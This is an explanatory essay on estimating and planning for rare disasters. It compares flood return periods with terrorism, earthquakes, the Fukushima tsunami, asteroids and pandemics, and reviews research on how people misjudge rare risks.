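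A short record can overstate a danger as well as understate it. If a flood that costs $100 million has a 1% annual chance, the true average loss is $1 million a year. About 74% of 30-year records contain no such flood, so planners who relied on them would estimate an average loss of zero. The other 26% contain at least one, and planners who relied on those would estimate $3.3 million a year or more, over three times the true average.

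Adding rare events to the calculation by guessing their frequency can introduce new errors. Alexander's average for nuclear terrorism, for example, depended on a frequency that nobody has measured. A planner who uses only the highest guess may go from ignoring a risk to overstating it. Etkin and his colleagues are right that rare events belong in the calculation, but planners should use a range of frequencies for each event and check whether the decision changes across that range.

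### What the two records can support

The range for an attack as large as September 11 is about as wide as the range for a 100-year flood estimated from 30 years of records.

| | One river with 30 years of records | Attacks worldwide, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Events used to fit the curve | 30 yearly peaks | About 1,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths |
| Size of the event in question | About 1.2 times the largest peak in a typical record | 5.5 times the next-largest attack |
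| 90% range for the return period | 25 to 540 years | 36 to 610 years across the four fits |
| Example of how fast the odds can change | Houston's 100-year rainfall became a 25-year rainfall over several decades | Deadly attacks became 20 times as frequent in seven years |

Although the ranges are similar, the terrorism estimate goes much further beyond its data than the river estimate does. The river estimate goes only slightly beyond what the gauge has measured, and hydrologists can check it against neighbouring rivers and mud left by old floods. Reich and Porter's curve for attacks with more than 100 deaths gives an attack as large as September 11 almost no chance over the four decades, with a 90% interval that reaches only 0.2%. A river record can therefore support a building rule, if the rule allows for an error of a few feet. The record of attacks can support the claim that another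 September 11 somewhere in the world is not absurdly unlikely, but it can't support a budget that depends on whether such an attack happens every 50 years or every 500.

The record is much stronger for smaller attacks. Excluding September 11, 33 attacks killed more than 100 people each between 1968 and 2008, or about one every 15 months. An analyst can estimate their rate by counting them, but 30 years of river records is too short to do the same for 100-year floods. The remaining uncertainty is whether the rate of attacks will continue.

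All these terrorism figures cover the whole world, whereas a builder needs the flood level at one address. When Clauset and Woodard looked only at developed countries, they estimated the chance of an attack as large as September 11 over the 40 years at either 3% or 22%, depending on the attack size at which they started the curve. A planner for one city has far fewer attacks to work with.

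## Do people underrate or overrate dangers they have not lately seen?

Most people judge whether a precaution is worth having by what they remember and have heard, rather than by records or statistical estimates. The two sides of the flood comparison disagree about how this misleads them. Defenders of precaution, such as Michael Chertoff, say that people neglect precautions after years without a disaster, while critics of security spending, such as John Mueller, say that people fear terrorism more than the danger warrants. Both sides can cite experiments and field studies.

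### Neglect on the flood plain

Robert Kates, a student of Gilbert White's, interviewed householders and shopkeepers in LaFollette, Tennessee, which had flooded in 1950, for a study published in 1962. He found that people struggled to imagine a flood much larger than those they had seen. He called them "prisoners of their experience", in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). They seemed to think that losses greater than those from the worst recent flood were not worth planning for.

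People also let their precautions lapse. William Travis's *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)* describes shopkeepers who stocked up on sandbags right after the flood. They later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time they were interviewed, they were not sure where the bags were.

Kates compared LaFollette with five other towns. In Aurora, Indiana, and Darlington, Wisconsin, most people were certain that more floods would come, and they had prepared, for example with pumps and a local warning system. In Desert Hot Springs, California, and Watkins Glen, New York, people thought floods unlikely and had done little or nothing. This comparison is weak evidence of neglect, because a town that floods often has a better reason to prepare.

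For *Limited Knowledge and Insurance Protection* (1977), Howard Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 states and 1,066 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Half had insurance against the local hazard. The federal government subsidised flood insurance heavily at the time, so an owner who weighed costs against benefits should usually have bought it. Yet when a flood devastated Rapid City, South Dakota, in June 1972, the whole city had 29 flood insurance policies.

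Over 60% of the uninsured did not know they could buy insurance. Among those in flood-prone areas who named the most they would pay, 27% named more than the actual premium. Most homeowners expected no federal aid, so expectations of government relief did not explain the lack of interest. The insured differed most from the uninsured in whether they thought the hazard serious and whether they knew someone with a policy. People who met both conditions were 55 percentage points more likely to be insured than people who met neither.

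The team also ran laboratory games in which the premium stayed the same while the odds and the size of the loss varied. Players insured against likely small losses but not against unlikely large ones, the opposite of what insurance is for. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people ignore a danger altogether if its probability falls below some threshold. The survey only partly fits this conclusion, because many Californians expected an earthquake to do more damage to their wooden houses than it probably would, and still had no insurance.

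### Insurance after a flood

If people judge flood risk by recent experience, they should buy insurance after a flood and drop it as the memory fades. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tested this with records of federal flood insurance policies in American communities from 1990 to 2007. He compared the number of policies per person before and after floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. The number rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked at 9% above its earlier level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer detectable.

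Price cannot explain this pattern, because a flood does not change an owner's premium. One more flood is also little reason to revise an estimate of the risk. The typical county had three of these floods in 18 years, or about one every six. Suppose a resident knows of eight floods in the past 50 years, a rate of 16%. Another flood the next year raises that to nine in 51, or 18%. A resident who remembers only the last five years, all of them dry, goes from an estimate of zero to one of 20%, then returns to zero when the flood drops out of memory. Policy sales rose and fell more like the second resident's estimate.

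Gallagher (2014) contrasted floods with a cluster of cancer cases that all appeared within three years. People responded to the cancer cases as the standard theory of learning from evidence predicts. He thought homeowners were less able to use flood information from decades ago, even though official flood maps summarise it for them.

Awareness of a flood can also fade from a community even if nobody forgets it, because people who saw it move away and newcomers never hear of it. Gallagher found some support for this. The extra flood insurance policies soon disappeared in growing communities, while the number of policies stayed near its peak in shrinking ones. But if newcomers were the main cause, counties with many new arrivals should have reacted more strongly to a flood, and they did not.

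Television had a large effect. In communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one, the number of insurance policies rose about a third as much as in the flooded communities. It made no difference how far they were from the water or how similar their flood history was to the flooded community's. Federal rules require some disaster victims to buy insurance in return for aid, which may explain part of the rise in flooded towns but cannot explain the rise in dry ones. Gallagher notes that some buyers in the dry towns may have been overreacting.

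A 9% rise takes a town from 100 policies to 109, so most people without insurance still did not buy it after a flood. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (2024) cites estimates that more than two thirds of flood-exposed properties are uninsured. Neglect explains only part of this. During Gallagher's period, most premiums were 30 to 40% above the expected damage, to pay for running the programme, so a household with enough savings could reasonably decline. Owners who owe nearly as much as their house is worth also have less of their own money to lose.

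### Voters and preparedness

Governments may neglect rare disasters because voters give them no reason to prepare. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for each county's usual vote and for national swings. Increasing relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, but spending on preparedness brought no measurable gain.

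The federal budget matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $7 estimate has a wide statistical margin, from roughly $1.60 to $13, and is an average over projects the government had chosen to fund. An additional project would probably save less per dollar.

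Voters rewarded only disaster relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may just have been grateful for the money, so the voting results don't prove that people forget about disasters between one and the next.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports two national surveys of Americans, one with 2,932 adults. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Many mentioned prevention before the interviewers did. Because people may not mean what they say in surveys, the researchers also collected ballot measures on disaster prevention from around the country, and found that voters passed them as often as other measures.

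Earlier surveys had similar results. When Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. People who lived in fire or hurricane zones were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short suggests that voters do not need figures on savings to favour prevention, because they grow up with proverbs about it.

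The surveys and the election results are compatible. A voter can want flood walls and still not know which president paid for one, since finished flood walls seldom make the news the way relief convoys do. Politicians may then draw the wrong lesson from the election results. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If so, Chertoff's complaint applies better to governments than to voters, though many voters still leave their own houses uninsured.

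### Fear after September 11

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the best-known estimate of the harm done by overreaction. In 2004 he compared American road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that 353 extra people had died because they drove to avoid flying, more than the passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the count to a full year and put the toll at about 1,500. The estimate of 2,300 deaths that Mueller and Stewart used came from economists who followed the effect for longer.

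These extra deaths are hard to estimate because so many Americans died on the roads in ordinary times, about 10,500 every three months. Gigerenzer's estimate of 353 extra deaths is about 3% of that. If fatal accidents were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 100, so an increase of 353 would stand out. But the weather, the economy and the price of petrol can also move the total by a few per cent, and the estimate depends on which earlier years the analyst treats as normal.

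Other researchers questioned both the number of extra road deaths and their cause. In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues reported that Americans as a whole had not driven more than expected after the attacks. Road deaths had risen in the Northeast, along with citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs, and Su's team blamed stress rather than the switch from planes to cars. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with state figures showing that driving had increased most in states near New York and in those with the best roads and most cars. Deaths had risen most where driving had. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, fewer people took trains, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in driving or in road deaths.

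So some people probably died because they avoided flying, but nobody knows whether the number was in the hundreds or the thousands. That doesn't settle whether their fear was unreasonable. In October 2001 nobody could rule out more hijackings, so a traveller who drove for a few weeks was responding to real uncertainty, though the same choice a year later is harder to defend.

In *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010) distinguish virgin risks, which people have neither met nor thought about, from experienced risks, which people know and have lived through. They propose that people raise their estimate of a risk's probability too much when a virgin risk first strikes, and too little when an experienced one strikes again. In their example, a reasonable person might raise the estimate from 0.01% to 1% after a disaster nobody had imagined, while people in practice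 raise it to 5%.

Kousky and colleagues rely mainly on house prices in St. Louis County, Missouri, before and after the Mississippi and Missouri flood of 1993. Between the 100-year and 500-year flood lines, where owners had rarely thought about floods, prices fell by 2 to 5%, whether or not the water had reached the house. On the 100-year flood plain, much of which flooded, prices hardly changed. The researchers argue that they should have fallen there too, since the flood was worse than any before it and changes to the rivers were increasing the danger. But sellers on the 100-year flood plain had to disclose the risk and many owners had to insure against it, so buyers may already have paid less for those houses. The researchers acknowledge that their theory is still a conjecture.

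People also misremember how worried they used to be. In a survey of law students published in 2003, about 40% said they had thought the risk of terrorism was higher before September 11 than they did when surveyed. Few of them can have thought so, since hardly anyone had imagined such an attack. People who believe they saw it coming have less reason to ask what else they have failed to imagine.

Vivid descriptions can lead people to overrate a danger even without an attack. Yudkowsky describes an experiment with business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, another $13.90 for both flights, and a third $7.44 for the entire trip. The entire trip includes the flight home, so insurance for it should be worth at least as much.

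People will also pay much more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it. *Reasoning about extreme events*, a review for the insurance industry by Vasiljevic, Weick and colleagues, describes a study of a $10 bottle of insecticide that injured 15 in every 10,000 users. Parents would pay $2.38 extra for a version that injured five, and $8.09 extra for one that injured nobody. The second version prevented 1.5 times as many injuries as the first, but parents would pay more than three times as much extra for it. A government that promises to prevent every attack appeals to the same preference.

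### Learning the odds from experience or from a description

In 2004 the psychologists Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev produced both errors in the laboratory by giving people simple choices between two options. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, so the certain loss is slightly better, rather like a fairly priced insurance premium.

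Half the participants read the odds, while the other half learned by pressing two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random, and they could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. The certain loss was the choice of 64% of those who read the odds and 28% of those who sampled. Over six such choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always as if those who read the odds gave the rare outcome more weight than those who sampled.

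Much of the difference came from small samples. The typical participant pressed the buttons 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. If a button produces a large loss 10% of the time, someone who presses it seven times has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing that loss. People are even more likely to miss rarer events. Someone who watches for a danger with a 1% chance each year has an 82% chance of not seeing it in 20 years.

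As with short flood records, most of these samples make the danger look nonexistent, and the rest make it look too common. Residents of a town all watch the same river, so they all worry too little or all worry too much.

Small samples are only part of the explanation. Hertwig and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen last, so even someone who had seen the rare loss early on might discount it. In 2018, Dirk Wulff and colleagues pooled many later experiments and confirmed that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they sample outcomes, although the difference was usually smaller than in the original six choices.

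Eldad Yechiam, Barron and Erev applied the idea to terrorism in 2005. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, foreign tourists stayed away from Israel, while Israelis' own use of hotels held up much better. The researchers argued that foreigners knew the attacks from news reports, which describe the danger, while Israelis had also gone out day after day and come home safely. Most people who are repeatedly exposed to a rare danger find that nothing happens. But the hotel figures do not prove that this experience made the difference, because foreigners could holiday in Greece instead, while Israelis could not so easily move their lives elsewhere.

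On this account, the two sides are describing people in different positions. The resident of a flood plain has lived through 20 years without a flood, while the television viewer has just seen an attack described in detail. One of Kunreuther's survey findings fits this account well. People who had lived longer on coasts and in earthquake country, where disasters are rare, took the hazard less seriously than newer residents did, but the reverse was true along rivers, which flood more often.

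Other findings fit less well. The players in Kunreuther's insurance games knew the odds and still ignored the rarest losses, while Hertwig's readers gave rare losses a lot of weight. One likely reason is that a 10% chance is large enough to worry about, while a much smaller one is easy to treat as zero. Flood maps also describe the odds, yet owners who could look at one still reacted to the latest flood. Vivid descriptions, such as footage of an attack, seem to cause alarm that a line on a map does not.

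Even insurers may have underrated terrorism and then overrated it. Vasiljevic and colleagues recount that insurers did not start treating terrorism as a separate risk after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, but that September 11 drove them out of the market.

### Other ways of stating the odds

If people ignore a 1% annual chance of a flood because it seems negligible, officials could describe the same risk as a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. In 1977, Kunreuther and colleagues similarly recommended that officials talk about the chance of a flood over the next 10 or 25 years.

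In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people take the risk of driving more seriously when it is stated over a lifetime instead of a single trip. They told some people that a car trip ends in death about once in 3.5 million times, and others that a lifetime of driving carries a 1 in 100 chance of death and a 1 in 3 chance of a disabling injury. About 10% of the first group said they would wear seat belts more, compared with 39% of the second. In 2006 Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found that people who read the chance of a flood over 30 years thought a house was in more danger than people who read the chance over one year.

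Both experiments recorded what people said, and people may feel more worried without paying for protection. The effect might also fade over years without a disaster. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, a paper that Kunreuther co-wrote, tested this in six experiments with real money at stake. Participants repeatedly decided whether to protect themselves, and learned after each decision whether a disaster had happened. Those who saw the odds stated for a longer period bought more protection, and the effect did not shrink with experience. That is encouraging, but an experiment compresses years into one session, and an owner who renews a policy every year has much longer to forget the figure.

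An official who states a flood risk over 30 years but the price of insurance over one year is steering the owner's decision. Suppose that a flood with a 1% annual chance would do $60,000 of damage to a house, and that insurance costs $800 a year. A 26% chance of a flood over 30 years makes the policy look like a good deal when compared with a single $800 premium. Over the same 30 years, however, the premiums come to $24,000, which is more than the expected damage of $18,000. An owner who would be ruined by the flood should still buy the policy, but one with ample savings need not.

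The same technique can make terrorism look trivial or alarming. An American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about 1 in 4 million a year, or 1 in 50,000 over an 80-year life. In a country of 330 million people, the same risk amounts to more than 80 deaths in an average year. The individual odds suit someone deciding whether to fly, and the national figure a government deciding what to spend.

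### Judging a standard by recent years

Officials who review flood standards forget floods just as other people do. If a flood influences people for nine years, as it did Gallagher's policyholders, a town with a 1% chance of a flood each year will have one in recent memory only about 9% of the time. The other 91% of the time, nobody will be worried when a review starts. A fixed review schedule does not solve this, because most reviews will still fall in quiet periods. Reviewers should start with the written record and the estimated losses, before anyone says how long it has been since the last flood.

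Reviews straight after a disaster have the opposite fault. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real lawsuit, in which a city had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge that could block a river. One group learned only what the city knew at the time, and 76% of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Another group also learned that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Telling people to disregard the outcome made almost no difference. A council that chose its standard sensibly can therefore expect people to call it wasteful before a flood and negligent afterwards.

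Knowing whether people underrate or overrate a danger is not enough to tell how much protection they should have. Suppose homeowners think a flood with a 1% chance each year has only a 0.1% chance, and so refuse to raise their houses at a cost equivalent to $600 a year. If the flood would do $40,000 of damage, raising the house saves only $400 a year on average, and they are right to refuse, though for a bad reason. If it would do $100,000 of damage, raising the house saves $1,000 a year, and the same error about the odds leads them to the wrong decision.

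Exaggerated fear is also a poor guide to spending. Suppose a security measure removes a 1% annual chance of an attack that would cost $5 billion. It saves an average of $50 million a year, so it is worth having at $20 million a year but not at $200 million. A public that thinks the chance is 10% would support it at either price, because people would expect it to save $500 million a year.

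## Which other rare hazards resemble floods?

Governments also plan for earthquakes, tsunamis, asteroid impacts, pandemics and financial crises, and for some of these they use return periods, as they do for floods. In his Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander grouped terrorism with earthquakes, influenza and asteroids because rare extremes dominate the harm from each. But a heavy tail alone does not make a hazard suitable for flood-style planning. Five questions give a better idea of whether it will work:

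- Is there a long record, or a physical trace, of earlier events?
- Do the odds stay put?
- Does the hazard respond to defences?
- Is there a ceiling on the damage? A known ceiling lets engineers design for the worst case, as they do for large dams.
- Does protection still help in an event larger than the design level?

| Hazard | Record or trace | Steady odds | Responds to defences | Ceiling on damage | Helps beyond the design level |
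|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River floods | Decades of gauge readings, older marks and mud | Roughly, but the climate and land use change | No | Yes, from weather and terrain | Raised floors often do, levees much less |
| Earthquakes | Written records and traces in faults | Mostly | No | Yes, from the length of the fault | Usually |
| Tsunamis | Written records and layers of sand | Mostly | No | Yes, but scientists have set it too low | Evacuation does, walls much less |
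| Asteroids | Craters and a census of the objects | Yes, and orbits are predictable | No | Only human extinction | Evacuation does for small ones |
| Pandemics | Four centuries of patchy death counts | No | Partly, because microbes evolve | Only the world's population | Yes |
| Financial crises | Long price records, but under changing rules | No | Yes, because traders adapt | Unclear, because losses spread | Partly |
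| Terrorism | Decades of worldwide records | No | Yes, because attackers choose | Unclear | Evacuation and hospitals do |

### Earthquakes

Engineers treat earthquake shaking much as they treat high water. They estimate the level of shaking that has a given chance of being reached at a site each year, then design the building for it. Until the late 1990s, American codes mostly used the shaking that has a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years. By the flood formula, this is an annual chance of 0.21%, or a return period of 475 years. Code writers then switched to shaking with a 2% chance in 50 years, which is an annual chance of 0.04%, or a return period of 2,475 years.

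They made the change because the 475-year level protected buildings better in some regions than in others. In San Francisco, where strong earthquakes are fairly common, the 2,475-year shaking is only about 1.5 times as strong as the 475-year shaking, and a well-designed building usually has enough reserve strength to survive it. In parts of the central and eastern United States, the 2,475-year shaking is several times as strong, so a building designed for the 475-year level could collapse. Engineers now design ordinary buildings for two thirds of the 2,475-year shaking and rely on reserve strength for the rest.

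Even so, two buildings designed for the same return period could have different chances of falling down. The 2012 edition of the International Building Code therefore adopted maps that aim for a fixed risk, a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. NEHRP (2012), the federal earthquake programme, called this a more consistent and better-defined level of safety. The calculation multiplies the annual chance of each strength of shaking by the chance that it would bring the building down. Suppose that a building has a 4% chance of collapsing in shaking between the 475-year and 2,475-year levels, a 30% chance in anything stronger, and no chance in anything weaker. Its annual chance of collapse is then

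0.17% × 4% + 0.04% × 30% = 0.019%

which comes to just under 1% over 50 years. The Dutch made a similar change when they replaced a required water level with a limit on the chance of flooding. Near the most active faults, the American maps cap the shaking that engineers must design for, so buildings there may have a higher risk than 1%.

The evidence about earthquakes goes back further than most river records. David Ropeik, a risk consultant, describes in Nautilus how geologists have found traces of large earthquakes that struck southern California every 100 to 150 years. In 2007 seismologists used such evidence to estimate that the state had a 46% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more within 30 years, and a 4% chance of one of magnitude 8 or more. These are equivalent to annual chances of about 2% and 0.14%. Planners can use the same American computer model, Hazus, to estimate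 losses from earthquakes and floods by replacing the data on shaking with a flood map.

Strain builds up on a fault between earthquakes, so an earthquake could be overdue in a way that a flood cannot. But this is hard to use for prediction. Moderate earthquakes at Parkfield, California, had come about every 22 years, and federal scientists expected the next one by 1993, but it came in 2004.

Building codes have been effective at keeping buildings standing in earthquakes. After the earthquake on Japan's Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024, government researchers surveyed 4,909 wooden buildings in the worst-hit towns. They found that 19.4% of those built before Japan tightened its code in 1981 had collapsed, compared with 5.4% of those built between 1981 and a further revision in 2000, and 0.7% of newer ones. Some of the difference probably comes from age, since old timber rots.

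A building can also meet the code and still be a total loss. In February 2011, shaking in central Christchurch, New Zealand, was well above the design level. Most modern buildings stayed up, though 115 of the 185 people who died were in one 1980s office block. Owners and officials later demolished more than 1,000 buildings in the city centre. Codes also work only if builders follow them. Earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey in February 2023. The country had had a modern code for 25 years, but many builders had not followed it, and the government had granted amnesties for unapproved buildings.

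American code writers now revise the rules for their earthquake maps about once a decade. The Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* describes the latest revision, which ran from 2015 to 2018 and shaped the 2024 building code.

### Tsunamis and the Fukushima accident

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, it based the design height on the 1960 tsunami from Chile. Dutch engineers once built dikes in much the same way, to hold the highest flood anyone had seen. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists the later estimates. The heights below are measured from a local sea-level mark, and the main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above it.

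| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height of the tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | New method from Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake offshore | 8.4–10.2 m, reaching 13.7–15.7 m on land |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a repeat of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data on tides and the sea floor | 6.1 m |

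On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 13 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* reports that the water around the main buildings reached 14 to 15 metres above the reference level, which left them standing in 4 to 5 metres of water. The earthquake had already cut off the plant's outside power. The water disabled 12 of its 13 emergency generators, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

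Researchers knew about the tsunami of 869 long before the Fukushima accident. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) cites a 1974 catalogue that rated it among Japan's largest tsunamis and referred to 19 studies of it, the earliest from 1868. In 2001 other researchers estimated that large tsunamis hit this coast every 800 to 1,100 years. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has a 4% to 5% chance of facing one. A hospital built to the 500-year flood level is more likely to flood over the same period, but that would not force a whole region to evacuate.

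TEPCO gave the National Research Council's committee several reasons for not acting on the 2008 results. It had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, and it wanted to know more about the source of the 869 tsunami. Yet a government research body had concluded in 2002 that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along that stretch of the ocean trench. TEPCO also searched for sand from the 869 tsunami and found some north of the plant, up to 4 metres above sea level, but none to the south. A seismologist who took part in the official investigation said the site naturally had no record of great damage, because a high cliff had stood there. TEPCO had cut the land down from 30 metres to 10 to build the plant, partly to make it easier to pump in seawater.

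Scientists had also underestimated how large an earthquake could be in the area. The official hazard map divided the sea floor into zones and did not account for an earthquake that broke through several at once. It gave an expected magnitude of only about 7.7. Some of the older figures came from a scale that understates earthquakes above about magnitude 8. The 2011 earthquake would have measured 8.2 on that scale, but its true magnitude was 9.0, which means it released about 16 times as much energy as an 8.2.

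The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake and survived a tsunami of about the same height. In 1968 its planners had interviewed local people and concluded that the highest likely tsunami was about 3 metres. But they also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights they did not know, and put the plant on ground at 14.8 metres. The earthquake lowered the site by a metre, but the main wave still did not reach the reactors.

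Synolakis and Kânoğlu conclude that TEPCO could have prevented the accident. The National Research Council is more cautious. It was puzzled that TEPCO showed so little urgency after 2008, and listed cheaper measures than a new sea wall, such as moving the generators uphill and sealing the entrances. These might not have kept the plant dry, but they might have reduced the damage and given the operators more time. Two precautions TEPCO took after a 2007 earthquake did help in 2011: a fire-fighting system that could also pump water into the reactors, and an earthquake-resistant emergency centre.

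Japanese courts have disagreed about what the executives should have known. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. In June 2025 a higher court overturned the order, finding that the tsunami was "not foreseeable", as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about 90 million yen in total, but found that the government was not liable because regulation could hardly have prevented the accident. Zhang (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that about 470,000 people had to leave their homes and more than 20,000 have not returned.

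A judge who calls the tsunami unforeseeable is deciding whether the executives had a legal duty to act on the evidence they had. A planner can act on weaker evidence. Even a one-in-ten chance that the 2008 calculation was right would have been a good reason to move a generator, though perhaps not to build a wall.

Since 2011, Japan has planned for two sizes of tsunami. Sea walls are meant to hold back the smaller ones, which come every several decades to a century or so. For tsunamis on the scale of 2011, which come about once in a thousand years, the plan relies mainly on evacuation, because a wall protects only against tsunamis up to the size it was designed for. Synolakis and Kânoğlu describe a breakwater at Kamaishi that cost nearly $1.5 billion and largely crumpled in 2011. On the island of Okushiri, a 4.5-metre wall built after a tsunami in 1983 was too low for the next one, ten years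 later. The government then spent over $600 million, about $130,000 for each resident, on an 11-metre wall and other rebuilding. By 2012 a third of the residents had gone.

### Asteroids

Earthquakes resemble floods in that planners estimate the risk of both from how often they have happened. Asteroids are less similar because astronomers can search for individual asteroids and calculate where each one will be.

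Suppose that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth once every 500,000 years on average. The chance of an impact in any given century is then 1 in 5,000. If astronomers find 95% of these asteroids and calculate that none of them will hit in the next hundred years, only the other 5% could, and the chance of an impact in that time falls to 1 in 100,000. The long-run average is still one impact every 500,000 years. The calculation assumes that the undiscovered 5% carry 5% of the original risk. That assumption needs checking, since some asteroids may be undiscovered because their orbits keep them close to the sun in the sky, where telescopes rarely look.

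The same method works for a single object. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Within days, more observations had cut the figure to almost nothing. It fell because astronomers had learned more about the asteroid's path, which had stayed the same. Another month of river measurements, by contrast, cannot show whether the 100-year flood will come in 2032.

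The census has worked well for the largest asteroids. Astronomers had found more than 90% of them when Ropeik wrote, soon after a fireball exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The head of NASA's programme told him that people had laughed at the idea twenty years earlier. NASA's yearly funding for the search had since grown from almost nothing to more than $20 million. But by 2025 astronomers had found slightly less than half of the asteroids more than 140 metres wide, which could destroy a city or a small country. They also cannot make a full census of comets from the outer solar system, because these may appear only a year or two before they arrive.

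Finding a dangerous asteroid is useful only if somebody can do something about it. In 2022 NASA successfully tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid that orbits a larger one, shortening the smaller one's orbital period by about half an hour. Nobody has yet had to deflect a dangerous asteroid.

### Pandemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), a team that included hydrologists, made the best attempt to treat pandemics like floods. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, they compiled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measured each one's intensity as the share of the world's population it killed per year. They then fitted the kind of curve engineers use for extreme floods, but let the number of epidemics per year vary over time.

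| Event | Intensity (deaths a year per 1,000 people) | Return period at the 2000–2019 rate of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths, as if nobody had tried to contain it | 2.63 | 209 years |
| Influenza of 1918–1920 | 5.7 | 400 years |

For the middle row, they put the chance of at least one such pandemic in a 100-year life at 38%. Penn's Duke University press release, *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought*, mistakenly attaches this 38% to a pandemic with a 2% annual chance. A 2% annual chance gives 87% over a century, and the 38% comes from the rarer event with a return period of 209 years. The release also quotes Gabriel Katul, who compares pandemics to the 100-year flood.

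Marani and colleagues estimate that the annual chance of a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 has varied between 0.27% and 1.9% since 1600. It was about 1.1% in 1918, a return period of 91 years, and had fallen to 0.25% by 2000–2019 because outbreaks had become less frequent. Planners today should therefore use a longer return period for the same disease than planners in 1918.

People's contact with animals could raise the odds again. Many new human diseases start in animals, and farming, hunting and clearing forests give them more chances to spread to people. Marani and colleagues cite research showing that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000. If the rate of new outbreaks tripled, the return period of a pandemic like the one in 1918 would fall from 400 years to 127, and the 38% chance would rise to 76%.

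Laboratory work can also cause outbreaks, and a record ending in 1945 is little help in estimating that risk. In 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus infected workers at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. An influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that many researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident is still in dispute. If 50 laboratories each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of starting a pandemic like that of 1918, together they would add 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of one, tripling it. Nobody knows the real figure, but it depends on how many laboratories do dangerous work and how carefully they do it, so governments can change it. Laboratories also develop the vaccines that make a pandemic less deadly.

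The return periods are less certain than the published range suggests. Marani and colleagues give 332 to 489 years for a pandemic like that of 1918, but they calculated this range by varying the historical figures by up to 50% either way. The range does not account for chance in which epidemics occurred, or for the choice of curve. Only 151 of the 395 epidemics were intense enough to help fit the curve's tail. That tail is also much heavier than the one for terrorism. An epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare, so the tail is too heavy for epidemic intensity to have a stable average.

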